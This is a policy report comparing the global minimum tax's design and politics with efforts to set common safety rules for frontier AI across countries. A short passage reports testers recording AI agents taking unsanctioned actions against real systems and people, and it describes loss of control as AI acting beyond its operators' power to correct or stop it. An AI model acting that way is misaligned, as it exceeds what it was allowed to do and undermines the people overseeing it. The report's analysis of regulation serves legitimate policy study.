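# Lessons from the global minimum tax for coordinating AI safety standards across countries

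## What the global minimum tax is and which AI safety rules exist

The global minimum tax, officially called Pillar Two, is a set of internationally agreed rules under which large multinational companies pay an effective tax rate of at least 15% in each country where they operate. It covers corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million, and the first countries applied it in 2024. The effective rate is the tax a group pays in a country divided by its profit there, both measured under common rules. Each participating country passes its own law, collects the tax itself and keeps the money.

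Governments agreed on the global minimum tax to stop undercutting one another's tax rates. Unusually, if one country taxes a company's profit below the minimum rate, another country may collect the difference. People who want common safety requirements for advanced AI face a similar problem, because AI companies work across borders and governments want their investment, so the tax may hold lessons for them.

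### How profit ends up in a low-tax country

Suppose a multinational group sells software in a country that taxes profit at 25%. Its local company makes a profit of €100 million before paying the rest of the group. The group keeps its patents and brand in a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and the local company pays that subsidiary €80 million a year to use them. The payment counts as a business cost, so the local company's taxable profit falls to €20 million and its tax falls from €25 million to €5 million. The other €80 million appears as profit in the zero-tax country, where the subsidiary may employ hardly anyone. Interest on a loan from one part of the group to another shifts profit in the same way.

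Tax authorities can dispute the price, since companies in the same group should charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. But no unrelated company sells a licence for that brand, so the right price is hard to prove.

The parent company's home country usually did not tax the €80 million. The OECD's *Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation* (2021) explained that most countries taxed only the domestic business income of their multinationals and assumed that some other country would tax the rest. The underlying rules date from the 1920s, when a foreign business meant a factory or a warehouse that an inspector could visit.

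Tax officials call all this base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS. The OECD's *Base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS)* puts the cost at $100–240 billion a year, or 4–10% of the world's corporate tax revenue, and says most of the schemes are legal. The high estimate is more than double the low one, which suggests how hard the practice is to observe.

### From a Franco-German plan to a working tax

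The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich countries that drafts common standards, including on tax. The G20 is a forum of the largest economies, including China, India and Brazil, which are not OECD members. The two bodies launched a joint project against profit shifting in 2013, according to the German Federal Ministry of Finance's *A worldwide reform to promote fair taxation and fair competition*. In 2016 they opened the work to other countries by creating the Inclusive Framework, which had 82 members at its first meeting and now has 147. Members take part on an equal footing, though a steering group of 28 countries leads the work.

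The project's early measures targeted specific methods of tax avoidance. France and Germany proposed the minimum tax later. Their *Franco-German joint declaration on the taxation of digital companies and minimum taxation*, from December 2018, dealt mostly with a 3% levy on the turnover of digital companies and mentioned a minimum tax only briefly. Within weeks, the minimum tax had become the higher priority. Wolters Kluwer's *The German Proposal for an Effective Minimum Tax on MNE Profits*, a commentary from January 2019, described a plan that the German finance minister was promoting at the OECD in close coordination with his French counterpart.

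The commentary openly described Germany's motives. A digital levy would fall mainly on American firms and might provoke punitive tariffs. A general shift of taxing rights to the countries where customers live would cost Germany money, because Germany exports so much. A minimum tax avoided both problems. It also meant that governments would check whether a group had paid enough tax, wherever it paid, instead of examining prices and corporate structures to put profit in the right place, as they did under earlier measures.

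The OECD formally took up the idea in the same month, according to the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The OECD Global Anti-Base Erosion (“GloBE”) proposal* (2020), and held a consultation that November. By July 2021, 134 countries and territories had accepted an outline with a rate of "at least 15%". On 8 October 2021, 136 of the Inclusive Framework's then 140 members agreed on exactly 15%. The same deal included Pillar One, which has still not taken effect and would give countries with many customers a share of the right to tax about 100 of the largest companies.

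The October statement made the minimum tax a "common approach". A member does not have to adopt the tax, but if it does, it must follow the agreed design. Every member also accepts that others may apply the rules, including to companies in its territory. Much of what came later depended on members accepting this even if they did not adopt the tax themselves.

Three rules determine which country collects the top-up tax, the extra tax that brings the tax on a group's low-taxed profit in a country up to 15%. The domestic top-up tax (QDMTT in the official texts) applies first and lets the low-tax country collect the money itself. The parent-country rule (IIR) lets the parent company's country collect what the low-tax country did not. The backstop rule (UTPR) lets other countries where the group operates collect the tax if neither of those countries has.

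The agreement exempts some profit linked to payroll and tangible assets, and countries can still compete at any rate above the minimum. Even judging only by these terms, the OECD was optimistic when it said "Yes", in its 2021 brochure, to the question of whether the agreement would end profit shifting through tax havens.

The timetable was also optimistic. Governments had planned to legislate in 2022 and apply the tax in 2023, but the EU approved its directive only on 14 December 2022. Member states then had until the end of 2023 to pass national laws, for fiscal years starting in January 2024, according to the European Commission's *Minimum corporate taxation*. The United Kingdom also legislated in 2023.

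In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement by executive order, objecting to "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income", and his administration threatened retaliation against countries that charged American firms a top-up tax. After a year of negotiation, the Inclusive Framework adopted the side-by-side package on 5 January 2026, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* called a "landmark decision". For fiscal years beginning in 2026 or later, the package exempts groups with an American parent from the parent-country rule and the backstop rule (Wolters Kluwer, *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*), but they remain subject to domestic top-up taxes.

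So the tax survives, but with a large gap. Zorka Milin, who co-directs a coalition for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* in September 2026 that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax", which seems about right.

### Who the AI rules are for, and what they guard against

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Most such models come from the United States and China.

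Legislators have focused on a short list of severe dangers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, found three on every American list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Newer state laws add loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

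Testers already see small versions of loss of control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 account in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

The same paper explains why the developer's location matters. A model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them. A country that hosts no frontier developer therefore has to govern models from "companies it cannot license or tax", although Pillar Two has slightly increased its ability to tax them.

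### The binding rules

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act sorts general-purpose models by compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations (a one followed by 23 zeros) must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ operations, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can apply these additional duties to a model below this threshold if it judges the model dangerous enough.

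Under the Act's timetable, the duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The duties are broadly worded, and the details are in a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign.

In the United States, the binding rules come from states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

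All three laws require a developer to write and publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which catastrophic risks the developer looks for and what it will do about them. The developer may redact trade secrets from the published version. It must also assess its models against the framework, take measures to reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Under these laws, a catastrophe is an event that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

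The laws differ mostly in scope, deadlines and outside checks. The table's description of the laws comes from CSIS, and the date of the Illinois audit comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Main duties fall on | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In the Code, with exceptions |
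| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with revenue of at least $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

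Raising the compute threshold tenfold greatly reduces the number of models covered. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outside estimates, and developers have released stronger models since, so the counts are a better guide to the gap between the two thresholds than to today's totals.

These requirements are light compared with those for, say, drug approval. The state laws that passed largely require what the leading companies were already doing. A tougher Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and no later state bill in the comparison has revived the shutdown requirement. Penalties are also modest. The maximum penalty for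 a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold.

The state laws could also be struck down or overridden. An executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them with a light national law, which Congress has not passed.

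### Promises and plans

At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Legislators in California and New York had also written outside evaluation into their bills but later removed it, in New York after fierce opposition.

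Companies' compliance with such promises is doubtful. Twenty companies signed an earlier set, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in May 2024. CSIS cites an independent tracker that graded the leading signatories' compliance. Anthropic got a B–, and the others got a C or worse.

China has rules for particular AI services and is planning more general legislation. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI lawmaking and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, from the Chinese outlet ifeng, November 2026). There is no text yet, so it is unclear whether the legislation will bind frontier developers as the European and American laws do.

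Elsewhere, many AI safety policies exist, but few are legally binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Sixteen addressed at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

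There is no binding international safety floor, meaning a minimum set of requirements that every participating country would impose on frontier developers. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but it covers general principles of human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no tests for frontier models. The European and American laws resemble each other, but no agreement between governments requires them to, so either legislature could end the resemblance by changing its law. CSIS attributes the resemblance to the fact that largely the same experts, campaigners and companies took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic.

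Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that AI moves too fast for one central body and that many overlapping forums will adapt better. They oppose a world agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their objection applies less to an arrangement like the minimum tax, which has no central enforcer and works through national laws that fit together.

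### Four questions for the comparison

Hardly anyone has published a direct comparison between the global minimum tax and AI safety rules. This report cites sources for the facts about each, but the lessons it draws from the tax for AI safety are mostly its own argument. That argument depends on four questions.

1. Undercutting: do countries compete for AI developers by keeping safety rules weak, as they competed for profits by keeping taxes low?
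2. Holdouts: what moves a country that refuses to join an agreement, or that joins and never puts it into law?
3. Enforcement from abroad: if the host country, where a developer is based or trains its models, does not enforce a safety requirement, can other countries do it instead? Unpaid tax is a sum of money that someone else can collect later. A safety test that nobody ran before a model's release is harder to make good.
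4. Exemptions: what is left of a common floor once the country that is home to many of the largest companies has negotiated its way out of part of it?

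## Why countries undercut each other on tax, and whether they do so on AI safety

A government that cuts its corporate tax rate collects less on the profit it already taxes, but hopes to attract profit from other countries. Whether the cut raises its total revenue depends on how much profit companies can move and on how other governments respond. A simple example shows how two countries can both end up worse off.

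### A tax-cutting game

Two countries each have 100 in profit that companies cannot move abroad, such as profit from shops and railways. Multinationals have another 200 that they can report in either country. This mobile profit goes to the country with the lower tax rate, or is split evenly if the rates are equal. Each government wants as much revenue as it can get.

When both charge 25%, each taxes 200 and collects 50. If country A cuts its rate to 20%, all the mobile profit moves there, so A taxes 300 and collects 60. Country B has only its own 100 left to tax and collects 25. If B also cuts to 20%, the mobile profit splits evenly again and each country collects 40.

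| | B charges 25% | B charges 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 25% | A collects 50, B collects 50 | A collects 25, B collects 60 |
| A charges 20% | A collects 60, B collects 25 | A collects 40, B collects 40 |

Whatever B does, A collects more by charging 20%. It gets 60 instead of 50 if B charges 25%, and 40 instead of 25 if B charges 20%. The same holds for B, so both cut their rates and each collects 40, when each could have had 50 if both had stayed at 25%. Neither can fix this alone, because a country that went back to 25% while the other stayed at 20% would collect only 25. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

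If the countries can choose other rates, the cuts continue. When each charges 20%, a country that cuts its rate to 19% collects 57 instead of 40. Undercutting stops paying only at about 8.3%, where even a country with all the mobile profit collects 25. It could collect the same amount by returning to 25% and taxing only the profit that cannot leave.

A 15% floor stops the countries from cutting their rates further while each still collects 30. It helps both, even though it is well below the rate they started from. But a promise to keep to the floor is not enough, because a country that charged 14% would collect 42. The global minimum tax removes this incentive by letting another country collect the difference, so companies gain little by moving their profit.

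A floor is less attractive to a small country. Suppose B is in roughly the position of a tax haven, with only 10 of profit that cannot leave. It can set its rate at 8.3%, low enough that A gains nothing by undercutting it, and collect 17.5 from that profit and all the mobile profit. With a 15% floor and the mobile profit split evenly, B would collect 16.5, while A's revenue would rise from 25 to 30.

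### Forty years of falling rates

Statutory tax rates, the rates written into law, have fallen much as the game predicts. The average across OECD countries fell from 47% in 1980 to 23% in 2021, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours tax competition. The Tax Foundation, another American think tank, found that the average had fallen in every region since 1980. Of 111 countries and territories in OECD data republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, 94 had a lower rate in 2021 than in 2000 and four had a higher one.

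The United States held its combined federal and state rate at 39% from 2000 to 2017, then dropped it to 25.8%, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The game suggests why a large economy can wait. If country A had 1,000 of profit that could not leave, a cut from 25% to 20% would reduce its tax revenue even if it attracted all the mobile profit.

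These averages do not prove that competition caused the fall. Governments may also have cut rates because economists told them that corporate taxes slow growth. And the statutory rate can differ greatly from the effective rate, which also depends on deductions and credits. Still, such a broad decline is hard to explain without competition, and even opponents of the minimum tax attribute much of it to competition.

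*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) finds that the decline seems to have slowed since the 2021 agreement. It also describes how a floor could help countries whose rates are well above it, because they come under less pressure to cut when low-tax countries raise their rates. Theorists disagree about whether high-tax countries would then raise their rates too.

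### Is tax competition a bad thing?

In the game, more revenue always counts as a gain. Critics of the minimum tax reject that assumption, and *The Tax Cartel*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), makes their case at length. It starts from the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that governments spend and tax more sensibly when residents can leave. The brief extends this argument to companies, saying that if a company can move, a government has to offer it good courts and clear laws in return for reasonable taxes.

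The brief adds that corporate tax discourages investment, and that workers pay for part of it. A 2018 study of German municipalities estimated that each additional euro of corporate tax reduced wages by about 51 cents. Corporate tax revenue in OECD countries also stayed at roughly 2.5% to 3.5% of GDP even as rates halved. On this view, governments that agree on a minimum rate behave like companies that fix prices.

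The revenue figures are hard to dismiss, but they are averages for mostly rich countries. Corporate tax provides 10% of tax revenue in the OECD, 15.6% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 19.2% in Africa, according to data that EACCNY republished. A loss of corporate tax therefore hurts poorer countries more. Steady revenue also doesn't show how much more governments would have collected without profit shifting, which is the loss the OECD tries to estimate.

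Tiebout's argument also depends on taxpayers giving up a country's services when they leave. The software group in the earlier example moves only its profit. It keeps its customers in the country that charges 25%, and still relies on the courts and roads there. The case for competition is stronger where a company moves a factory, and the minimum tax partly allows for this through its exemption for payroll and tangible assets.

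The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. ICLE accepts that each government "had an incentive to cut its own rate", but it disputes that governments should have had the extra money.

### Three races in AI

Warnings of a "race to the bottom" in AI often mix three kinds of competition. Governments compete for investment, especially in data centres. Companies compete to release the most capable models. States, above all the United States and China, compete for AI capability and the military advantage it may bring. The competition for investment most closely resembles tax competition.

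Argentina is openly competing for AI companies on both tax and regulation. In June 2026 President Javier Milei promised them the world's most attractive legal and tax framework in a *Financial Times* article, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026). In October he told the US Chamber of Commerce, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." A bill would tax projects worth at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries at a corporate rate of 15% instead of 25%, according to ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026), an Associated Press report. The bill cleared a Senate committee in November, and the full Senate could debate it from December, according to Premici (2026), in *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI*.

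The bill's proposed tax rate equals the global minimum, which may or may not be deliberate. AI safety has no global minimum standard, and Milei promises no AI safety rules at all.

So far there is little sign that the promise of no rules attracts investors. OpenAI, Amazon and Google have all sent representatives to meet Milei or his aides. But in the report that ABC News carried, a manager at a Polish energy company planning a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia talked about fights over access to the grid in the United States and Europe. The company has no customer yet. Argentina is behind its neighbours, which advertise cheap land, renewable power and fibre-optic links. A data centre there could also run models trained and tested elsewhere, so its location is weak evidence of which safety rules the developer follows.

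### Have governments weakened their rules?

Argentina is promising not to write rules. A closer parallel to a tax cut would be a government weakening rules it already had, or was about to adopt, for fear of losing developers.

California came close to this in 2024. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), say technology companies used the innovation race to press Governor Newsom into vetoing SB 1047, that year's safety bill. But he signed SB 53 a year later. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* lists it among several AI laws California has adopted while federal officials push for lighter rules. Industry pressure seems to have delayed and softened the rules without preventing them.

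European leaders have also cited foreign competition as a reason for lighter rules. According to Lancieri and colleagues, a 2024 expert report for the European Commission's president described the AI Act and the EU's privacy law as too complex and recommended reforms to protect Europe's position in AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron said that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" (quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin). These statements show what politicians worry about, but they are weaker evidence of undercutting than a change in the law would be. The Act's duties for general-purpose models still took effect in August 2025.

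In January 2025 President Trump issued an order cancelling several of his predecessor's AI safety measures. In a summary of their work for the website ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues describe the order as a possible invitation to companies to move operations to the United States, but they do not name any company that moved in response.

### Do developers move?

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of such arguments. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the country with stricter ones. OpenAI has an obvious interest in giving this warning. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) also says that developers might move to avoid safety audits, but gives no example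 of one that has.

Lancieri and colleagues consider this kind of evasion "relatively rare", even among companies with digital products. Their clearest example is an older one from copyright. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence, and then offered Google Books in Europe without facing European copyright liability for the scanning.

AI developers could do the same. The AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU, which gives them a reason to train there. The safety duties are harder to escape this way because the Act covers companies whose models affect the EU market, wherever they are based.

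More often, companies have kept products out of a market. Apple and Meta held back AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, withdrew from the EU and the UK over regulatory risk, according to an opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026), an investment forum that favours lighter regulation. Unlike a company that shifts profit on paper, one that keeps a product out of Europe loses its customers there. The threat to withdraw can still pressure a government, especially if voters want the product.

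The lack of known relocations is only mildly reassuring, because many leading frontier developers are already in the United States, where binding rules are few and light, and so have had little reason to leave. It would make no sense for a company to move to avoid publishing a safety framework, but it might consider moving if it were required to delay a profitable model for six months.

Ireland presented itself as the EU's low-tax, low-regulation country, and technology companies brought it well-paid jobs and exports. Lancieri and colleagues write that Ireland kept those gains while other EU countries bore much of the cost, and that Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with matching incentives. In their ProMarket summary, they add that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of EU privacy law. If this strong accusation is right, countries can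 undercut one another through weak enforcement even when they share the same law, and an AI safety floor would have to guard against weak enforcement too.

### The race between companies

A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals a month to release theirs. All developers might prefer that everyone test for longer, but each has a reason to cut its own testing short. Countries face the same problem when they set tax rates, except that they risk losing revenue rather than time and market share.

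Competition rewards some kinds of safety. When customers complain that a model is unreliable, its developer hurries to fix it. But a customer who uses a model for accounting has little reason to check whether it could help someone else make a weapon.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related problem mathematically. In the model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard with strict penalties, then one company develops a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules imposed only on the second company can backfire. Suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off than they would be without regulation, because the rules commit each company to doing its part.

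The result supports the idea that companies, like countries in the tax game, can benefit from a floor that binds them. But the two companies in the model are partners in a supply chain, so the result does not show that two competing frontier developers would gain in the same way. The model also assumes penalties far stricter than those in the American state laws.

### The race between states

States may also resist safety rules because they fear falling behind a rival. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes this as two loops driven by the same insecurity. In one, a government that feels threatened invests heavily in AI, and its growing capability makes its rivals feel threatened and do the same. In the other, insecurity makes governments unwilling to accept binding international rules.

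This describes how the race might work and includes no measurements, but it fits the behaviour of the two leading powers. Chatham House, a British think tank, says that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance. It argues that the United States sees no reason to let an international agreement restrict companies it could regulate at home, while China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

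Some accounts overstate how much countries undercut each other on AI safety. In an earlier report, the Takshashila Institution (2026) wrote that every major power chose "innovation over accountability" in 2025, but the EU's AI Act is an obvious exception. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also calls the idea that Chinese AI is a "wild west" largely a myth. If so, American politicians who oppose safety rules because they think China has none are acting partly on a mistaken view of China.

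### How AI safety differs from tax

Frontier AI developers can move between countries less easily than profit can, but more easily than a steelworks. A company can shift profit abroad with a new contract between two of its own parts. A developer needs skilled staff, a large supply of electricity and data centres full of scarce chips, which take much longer to move, and a government can seize the physical assets. However, a company can copy a trained model's files across a border in hours, and its engineers can rent computing power abroad without leaving home.

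The larger difference is that weak safety rules can harm countries that gained no investment and never competed for any. A tax cut reduces other countries' revenue, while weak safety rules in a host country may lead to a cyberattack or an epidemic elsewhere. Suppose weak rules bring the host a gain of 10 and create an expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) of 40, spread evenly over ten countries, including the host. The host bears a harm of only 4, so it keeps the weak rules, although the ten countries together lose 30.

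This also weakens the AI version of Tiebout's argument. Competition between countries could improve safety rules if it led them to find cheaper ways of preventing the same harm. But a host country that bears a tenth of the harm has too little reason to prevent it, and developers may reward it for not trying to.

The case for a safety floor does not depend on proof that countries undercut each other. There would be little need for a minimum tax if profits could not move between countries, but weak safety rules in a country that hosts AI developers could endanger everyone else even if no developer ever moved.

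### What a common floor could slow

A minimum safety standard would probably help most with the race between companies. If every frontier developer had to run the same tests before release, none would fall behind a rival by running them. The standard would have to cover all serious competitors, though. If it left out Chinese developers, American ones would still have a reason to object, and vice versa.

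A minimum safety standard could stop governments from offering weak safety rules to attract investment. They would still compete with tax breaks, cheap power and quick building permits, much as Koch and colleagues found that low-tax countries now compete through other incentives. That would be an improvement for safety, because a subsidised data centre may waste public money but does not make a model more dangerous in the way that skipping a test does. The immediate benefit might be small, since there is little evidence so far that safety rules decide where developers invest.

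A floor has the least to offer in the race between states. Two countries competing on tax can both gain revenue, but two rivals in AI cannot both be ahead. A government that cares only about its lead may gain nothing from mutual restraint, because the gap could be the same whether both countries hurry or both hold back. It has reason to accept a floor only if it also fears what AI systems could do. Lancieri and colleagues thought in 2025 that broad international harmonisation would require something like a shared belief that AI threatens humanity, and they saw no such agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither the dialogue nor the channel commits developers in either country to test their systems.

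## Setting a common floor: a tax rate compared with a safety requirement

A common floor stops undercutting only if governments can tell when a country has gone below it. Under the global minimum tax, they can tell by calculating a percentage. AI safety has no comparable measure, and the steps of the tax calculation help explain why.

### Which companies the tax covers

*Council Directive (EU) 2022/2523* (Council of the European Union, 2022) turned the agreed model rules into EU law. It covers a group if its worldwide revenue reached €750 million in at least two of the previous four years, so one unusually good or bad year is not enough on its own to change whether a group is covered.

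The rules count the revenue of the whole group, meaning every company whose results appear in the parent's accounts because the parent controls it. A company therefore cannot escape the minimum tax by dividing its business among subsidiaries. Separate rules cover mergers and groups that split into independent companies.

According to the tax news site Regfollower, the threshold comes from earlier rules under which large multinationals report their results country by country. It is a crude measure of size, since a group with revenue of €740 million can still pay nothing in a tax haven. Koch and colleagues note that groups below the threshold keep the full benefit of low tax rates. But the threshold spares smaller companies an expensive calculation.

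The directive exempts governments, non-profit organisations, pension funds and some investment funds. A covered group may also exclude any country where its average revenue is below €10 million and its average profit is below €1 million.

### From company accounts to an effective rate

The calculation starts with the profit in the financial accounts of the group's companies in a country. A short list of adjustments then brings that figure closer to what a tax authority would count as profit.

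Suppose a group has one subsidiary in a low-tax country, and the subsidiary's accounts show €97 million of profit after tax. The group adds back €5 million of income tax to get profit before tax, then subtracts €3 million in dividends that the subsidiary received from another company in the group. It also adds back a €1 million fine that the subsidiary had deducted, because fines of €50,000 or more do not count as a cost. The adjusted profit is €100 million.

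The group then works out how much tax to set against that profit. Only income taxes count, not sales, payroll or property taxes, according to the OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell*. The directive also leaves out any tax the group does not expect to pay within three years.

A company's effective tax rate can look too low when tax rules and accounting rules spread a cost differently over time. Suppose a company buys a machine for €10 million. The tax authority may let it deduct the whole price at once, while its accounts spread the cost over ten years. The company then pays little tax in the first year and more later. The rules therefore count tax that the accounts record as due later, at a rate of no more than 15%. If the company has not paid that tax after five years, the tax usually stops counting, though there are exceptions for equipment and research spending.

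The effective rate is then a simple division:

effective tax rate = adjusted income tax in the country ÷ adjusted profit in the country

In the example, €5 million divided by €100 million gives 5%. A group with several companies in the country divides their total taxes by their total profits, net of any losses.

Governments could have chosen a different average. The OECD's consultation considered averaging across the whole world, within each country or not at all, as International Tax Review's *OECD GloBE consultation focuses on details but overall design remains hazy* reported. The OECD still listed this as a point of disagreement among members in its 2020 blueprint.

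Whether tax rates are averaged by company, by country or worldwide can greatly change what a group owes. Take a group with two companies that each earn €50 million. One pays €15 million in tax and the other pays nothing. If both are in the same country, the group's effective rate there is 15% and it owes no top-up. If they are in different countries, the untaxed company has a rate of 0%, and the group owes €7.5 million before any exclusion. Worldwide averaging would have reduced that to zero. If the rate were calculated separately for each company, the group would owe €7.5 million even when both were in the same country.

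### From the effective rate to the top-up

When the effective rate is below 15%, the basic formula is:

top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − substance exclusion)

The substance exclusion (SBIE in the official texts) exempts some of the return on real operations, such as factories and staff. In the long run it equals 5% of payroll plus 5% of the value of tangible assets. Both percentages start higher and fall to 5% over ten years. If the subsidiary in the example has a payroll of €20 million and tangible assets of €40 million, the long-run calculation is as follows.

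| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate | €5m ÷ €100m | 5% |
| Gap to the minimum | 15% − 5% | 10 percentage points |
| Substance exclusion | 5% × €20m + 5% × €40m | €3m |
| Profit subject to top-up | €100m − €3m | €97m |
| Top-up tax | 10% × €97m | €9.7m |

The low-tax country has the first claim to the €9.7 million. Including the €5 million the group already owed, its total tax is €14.7 million, or 14.7% of its profit. So a group can comply fully and still pay slightly less than 15%. The directive's full formula also adds corrections for earlier years and subtracts any domestic top-up tax.

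### Why tax could have a single rate

Governments that disagree about much else in corporate taxation could still bargain over one number, the minimum rate. A country at 14% is below the 15% floor, however its tax code is written. Regfollower adds that the designers preferred formulas and clear definitions where possible, to avoid disputes over subjective rules.

They could also work from the accounts that large companies already prepare for shareholders and lenders, which outside auditors check. A manager who understates profit to reduce the top-up tax also makes the company look worse to investors, which discourages some kinds of cheating.

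The OECD slightly overstates the uniformity of financial accounts when it describes them as a base that is "harmonised across all jurisdictions". The EU directive accepts international accounting standards and the national standards of listed countries, including the United States, China, India and Japan. These standards can treat the same transaction differently. If a difference changes the result by more than €75 million in a year, the group has to correct for it.

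Finally, the group in the example can remove its whole shortfall by paying €9.7 million, whichever government receives it.

Even so, the calculation is hard to maintain. The model rules run to about 45 pages, plus 15 pages of definitions. The OECD's web page *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* lists a new edition of the official commentary from May 2026 and guidance from September 2026 on which taxes count. The January 2026 package also added a simplified calculation. A group whose effective rate in a country is at least 15% on that calculation owes no top-up tax there and can skip the detailed calculation, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

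### What could an AI safety floor measure?

Existing laws and proposals offer at least five candidates. Each tells a regulator something useful, but none works as an effective safety rate.

| Measure | What a regulator can check | Main weakness as a safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much calculation went into a model | Says little about danger or safeguards |
| Developer revenue | The company's accounts | Measures only size |
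| Published safety framework | Whether it exists and whether the developer follows it | Each developer sets its own standard |
| Required tests | Whether the developer ran them | A developer can run a test and ignore the result |
| Test results | Scores on particular dangers | Scores date, and depend on how the test was run |

Training compute looks the most like profit, since developers can count it and legislators can set a threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain how loosely it can track a model's capabilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's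 failed bill, SB 1047.

Compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its main training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on work it had to repeat after failures and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The main run is below a threshold of 10²⁶, but the total is above it. Two countries with that threshold could therefore disagree about whether it covers the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect developers to exploit unclear counting rules to keep models just below the threshold.

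Revenue is much easier to check, but a revenue test can miss a company that spends heavily before it sells anything. A start-up with billions from investors and no product would fall below the revenue threshold for the main duties in California and New York. Above the threshold, more revenue does not make a company's models safer.

### Frameworks and tests

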